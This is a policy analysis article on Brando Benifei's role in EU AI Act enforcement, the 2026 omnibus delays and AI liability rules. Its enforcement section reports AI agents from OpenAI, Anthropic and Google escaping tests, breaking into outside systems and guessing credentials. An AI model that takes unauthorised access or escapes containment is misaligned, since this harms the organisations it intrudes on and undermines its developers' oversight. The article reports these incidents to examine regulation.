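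Other EU laws cover some of the risks that worried Benifei. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires the biggest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights and elections. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, who sees that act as the main law covering such risks from ChatGPT. But she notes that it does not regulate how developers build or train models, so it can't replace the AI Act. This supports a narrower code for the risks of a particular service, but it supports Benifei's position on risks that come from the model itself and pass into every product built on it.

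The Commission has since described the law in terms closer to his. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "threats to fundamental rights" beside the Code's four named risks among those that providers of the most advanced models must address.

### Enforcement and the escaped agents

The duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's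 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as its "first tool of choice", and to keep its formal powers in reserve. It is also short of staff. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget.

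Days before the powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then said its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test after guessing login details that it took to be part of the exercise.

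In late August the Commission sent its first requests for information under the Act to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). A Commission spokesman told AFP that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Some providers had still not published the summary of training data that Article 53 requires, and the Commission pressed them for it separately. Benifei had singled out this requirement in 2024, and it had applied to new models for a year.

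It is less clear that the Act covers an escape during testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally refers to planned trials, and these developers had meant to keep their models away from real systems. The Commission says the duty to reduce systemic risks applies from a model's main training run until its retirement. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is a product law that depends on concepts such as "placing on the market".

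The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared code. This implies that the Commission thinks at least the duty to report incidents can extend to tests.

Benifei told Soares that the AI Office could get access to models, evaluate them independently, require providers to reduce risks and ultimately "restrict or recall dangerous models placed on the EU market". He thought it needed "political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately". He called for clearer rules against corporate irresponsibility, backed by fines that would deter companies, but did not want to ban research. He described the powers accurately, but recalling a model "placed on the EU market" does not help with one that has never been released. His call for clearer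 rules suggests that he also sees a gap, and he has since argued for new liability rules.

Benifei was milder than Axel Voss, an EPP member who had feared in 2022 that the Act would hold back AI development. By autumn 2026, Voss was complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The AI Office then sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic individually, having found the documents each had volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources thought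 the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not announced a fine, an order to reduce a risk or a recall against any provider.

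## What has he done about the Act since his re-election in 2024?

Benifei works mainly on trade in his third term. He coordinates the S&D members of the Parliament's international trade committee, chairs its delegation for relations with the United States and sits on the constitutional affairs committee, according to his speaker biography for AI Week, an Italian conference on AI. He is now only a substitute on IMCO, the committee for which he negotiated the Act, so he can speak at its meetings but votes only in place of an absent full member. He is also a substitute on the legal affairs committee, which deals with liability law.

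### The working group

His formal link to the Act is a working group that IMCO and LIBE set up in 2024 to follow how the Commission applies it. The two committees were worried about how openly the Commission was staffing its AI Office and what part civil society would play, according to CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation*. They modelled the group on earlier ones for the EU's two big platform laws. The news service MLex, quoted in CAIDP's *European Parliament Sets Up Working Group to Oversee Implementation*, said the group's aim was to "maintain pressure on the European Commission".

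Kroet reports in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers* that Benifei co-chairs the group for the internal market committee (IMCO) and Michael McNamara for the civil liberties committee (LIBE). As in 2021, a Socialist represents IMCO and a Renew member represents LIBE. But McNamara entered the Parliament only in July 2024, so only Benifei negotiated the Act.

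The group first met on 24 October 2024 in Strasbourg. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *European Commission to brief EU lawmakers on AI Act's implementation progress* that the Commission was to brief members on the Code of Practice, its planned guidelines on the bans and a voluntary scheme for companies that wanted to comply early. Benifei told Bertuzzi that day that the Parliament would keep pressing the Commission not to scale down its ambition.

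The working group's members can invite officials, question them, and ask for documents or a chance to comment on drafts, but they can't make the Commission do anything. Regulamento IA's *Working Group*, a copy of the group's official page, gives the group's purpose as "monitoring and scrutinizing" and traces it to a decision by the two committees' coordinators. No law gives the group powers of its own. Parliament can veto some of the secondary rules the Commission makes under the Act, but the working group can't.

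Its influence therefore depends on publicity and on the Commission's wish to stay on good terms with the Parliament. Kroet expected most of the group's discussions to be closed to the public, but the co-chairs report back to their committees in public. The European Parliament's page on the group lists a report every month from January to May 2025 and fewer after that. On 4 February 2026 the group heard from the drafters of a second code of practice, on labelling AI-generated content, and questioned Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, about a Commission proposal to postpone much of the Act.

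### The AI omnibus

In June 2023, a week after the Parliament adopted its mandate, Benifei had instead planned to ask the governments to apply parts of the Act early, perhaps only to certain systems such as generative AI, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue*. The final law partly did this by applying in stages, with the bans first and the duties for general-purpose models second. The high-risk duties were to come later, and the 2026 AI omnibus law postponed them further.

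| Rules | Original start | Start under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
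| Ban on "nudifier" systems | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. It blamed slow preparation by national governments and said companies needed time to adapt to complex rules, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

The best argument for delay was the lack of technical standards. The Act requires a high-risk system to have appropriate accuracy, for example, but gives no figure. Standards set specific tests for such requirements, and a company that follows the officially recognised ones can presume that it complies with the law. Without them, the Turin firm with its recruitment tool would have had to decide from August 2026 how much testing was enough, and a regulator might have disagreed. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, warned in February that "standards will not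 be ready". It wanted lawmakers to pass the delay quickly and take longer over the rest of the omnibus.

Soares (2026) pointed out in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that delay might let some systems escape the rules for good, because the rules are not retroactive. If the Turin firm puts its tool on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it later changes the design significantly. EDRi objected to reopening the law at all, arguing in *AI Omnibus deal* that the Commission should have supported the Act with guidance, resources and timely work on standards.

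Both sides accepted that the standards mattered, and the lack of them was a good reason to give companies some extra time. It was a weaker reason to exempt systems sold during that time, since lawmakers could have set a separate deadline for existing systems.

Benifei did not lead the Parliament's work on the omnibus. In January 2026 IMCO gave that job to Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and LIBE gave it to McNamara, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). Benifei's working group could question the AI Office about the proposal, but Kokalari and McNamara drafted and negotiated the Parliament's changes. Kokalari wanted "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules", she said in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

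The plenary adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) does not list Benifei as voting for, voting against or abstaining, and shows no later correction from him. His name is also missing from the votes taken just before and just after, so he was probably away and not avoiding this vote in particular.

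The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the plenary approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The governments adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), about a month before the high-risk duties would have begun. The process took just over seven months, while the Act itself took almost three years from the Commission's proposal to the Parliament's final vote.

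Most of Benifei's group supported the final text. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists 114 S&D members in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining, while 7 did not vote. These totals do not show how Benifei voted. In 2023 he wanted early application, and in 2024 he warned about the Commission's ambition. Both positions suggest that he opposed delay, but he took them before the problem with the standards was so clear, and they may not reflect his view of the final deal.

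Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, mainly because the groups to the right of the EPP wanted more deregulation. Three of them accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that they complained the changes did not go far enough, while the Greens and the Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. Most of the Greens still voted in favour, and both groups welcomed the ban on "nudifier" apps.

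That ban followed a scandal involving Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. It covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities without consent. According to the European Parliament's announcement of the deal, companies may not sell a system for this purpose or without reasonable safety measures against it, and users may not use one to make such images. The omnibus lengthened the list of banned practices, as Benifei had tried to do in 2023. It also gave the AI Office a larger share of enforcement for certain systems built on general-purpose models, a small step towards the strong European authority that the Parliament had wanted in 2023.

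But the postponement delays two other results of those negotiations, the fundamental rights impact assessment and the approval procedure for police searches of recorded footage. Both are duties on users of high-risk systems, so they do not apply until December 2027.

### Who compensates the victims?

The Act lets authorities fine a company but does not provide compensation for the people the company harms. Since 2025, Benifei has been pressing the Commission to propose rules on compensation. He discussed the gap with Jahangir (2026) in October 2026 for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Four days later, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) summarised his argument.

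Suppose an employer uses the Turin firm's tool and it wrongly rejects a qualified applicant because of a bias the firm never tested for. Once the high-risk duties apply, a national authority could fine the firm. The fine would go into public funds, and the applicant would get none of it.

To get compensation she would have to sue and, under ordinary fault-based rules, prove that somebody was careless and that this caused her rejection. The employer, the Turin firm and the American developer of the underlying model might each blame one of the others, and they hold nearly all the evidence. Benifei thinks fault and causation are especially hard to prove when an AI system makes decisions autonomously, because no person chose the harmful step.

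The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped with part of this. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and presumed causation in defined circumstances. In the applicant's case, a court could have ordered the firm to disclose its records on the tool. If she showed that the firm had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, and that the breach had probably influenced the tool's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The firm could have tried to disprove this.

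The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In April, Benifei and Axel Voss of the EPP wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and two commissioners. They asked for an updated version of the directive in the next digital simplification package, planned for the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. The package came in November and contained the AI omnibus, changes to data law and a proposal on digital wallets for businesses, but nothing on liability.

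Benifei's former lead committee, IMCO, opposed him on the AI liability directive. On 20 May 2025 it voted by 32 to 15 for an opinion rejecting the directive outright, Agence Europe reported in *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. The charge that the directive was premature had some merit. Neither the Act's high-risk duties nor the EU's revised product liability rules applied yet, so nobody could know from experience which victims they would fail to help.

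The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, saying the governments were unlikely to agree on it. On 3 December the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

The agent incidents of summer 2026 revived the dispute. In a plenary debate on international rules for AI on 22 October, several members asked for the directive back. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, told them that it had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

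His first point is about whether the law could pass and doesn't address whether victims need it. His second answers Benifei directly and is partly right. The revised directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence and can presume some facts in the victim's favour. People injured by a faulty AI system should therefore find it easier to win compensation.

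But that directive protects only individuals, and only against certain kinds of damage, chiefly death, injury, and the loss of private property or data. It does not cover discrimination alone, so the rejected job applicant would still depend on other laws. A company also could not use the directive if an escaped AI agent broke into its servers.

Kokalari objected to new rules in general. She said in the debate that the Greens and Socialists seemed to live on a "different planet" when European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she also argued that the EU already had a full rulebook in the Act. Part of that rulebook is not yet in force because of the postponement she negotiated. Even when all of it is in force, fines will not compensate anyone, which was Benifei's point.

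The dispute follows party lines less closely than that exchange suggests. Voss, who belongs to Kokalari's group, called in the same debate for international inspections of AI with liability requirements. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Benifei has identified a gap, but bringing back the 2022 text unchanged would not close it. Claimants would usually still have had to prove fault, and the power to order disclosure applied only to high-risk systems. A general-purpose agent that escapes from a test may not count as high-risk. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that expressly covers testing and development. Benifei and Voss's 2025 letter also asked for an update, but they sent it well before the escapes made this problem obvious.

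### AI at work and in trade agreements

Benifei also called in 2024 for a separate directive on AI at work. That autumn, Kroet reported that Brussels expected to make more workplace rules in the new term. The EU has not adopted such a directive. The Act's duties for AI used in hiring and managing workers are among those that now start in December 2027.

He has had more success in his new field. On 20 May 2026 the Parliament adopted his report on AI and trade by 527 votes to 62, with 59 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements*. As an own-initiative report, it sets out what the Parliament wants but does not bind the Commission. It still matters in negotiations because the Commission needs the Parliament's consent for most trade agreements.

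The passage closest to his work on the Act is about access to AI systems. Trade agreements often forbid governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, to protect trade secrets. If such a clause had no exception for regulators, an American provider could argue that the AI Office was breaking the agreement by asking to examine its model. The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that "protect regulatory autonomy" and preserve the technical access regulators need to enforce the Act. It also calls for civil society and independent researchers to have access to source code and algorithms, which goes well beyond what the Act gives them.

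Some of his concern about work reappears here. Members ask the Commission to assess, before concluding a free trade agreement, which sectors AI is likely to affect and what its use will do to workers' rights and the environment.

Other passages sound less like Benifei, such as the warning that "premature or excessive regulatory intervention" can harm innovation and investment. Kokalari might have made the same argument for the omnibus. The warning may have been a concession to win a broad majority. Every EPP, S&D and Renew member who voted supported the resolution, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*.

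The text also warns that "some external interference" could dilute the EU's standards on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights, and urges the EU to keep defending them. It does not name the United States in that passage, although the American government opposes international regulation of AI. In October 2026 Uuk relayed a Politico report that Virkkunen would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite this opposition.

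As chair of the delegation, Benifei has regular contact with members of the US Congress, but he can't negotiate for the EU in that role. His trade report sets out a way to proceed without American agreement. In it, he asks the Commission to work towards a minimum level of protection worldwide against the most serious risks, while a smaller coalition of like-minded partners moves faster on stricter standards and shares the cost of computing and testing facilities.
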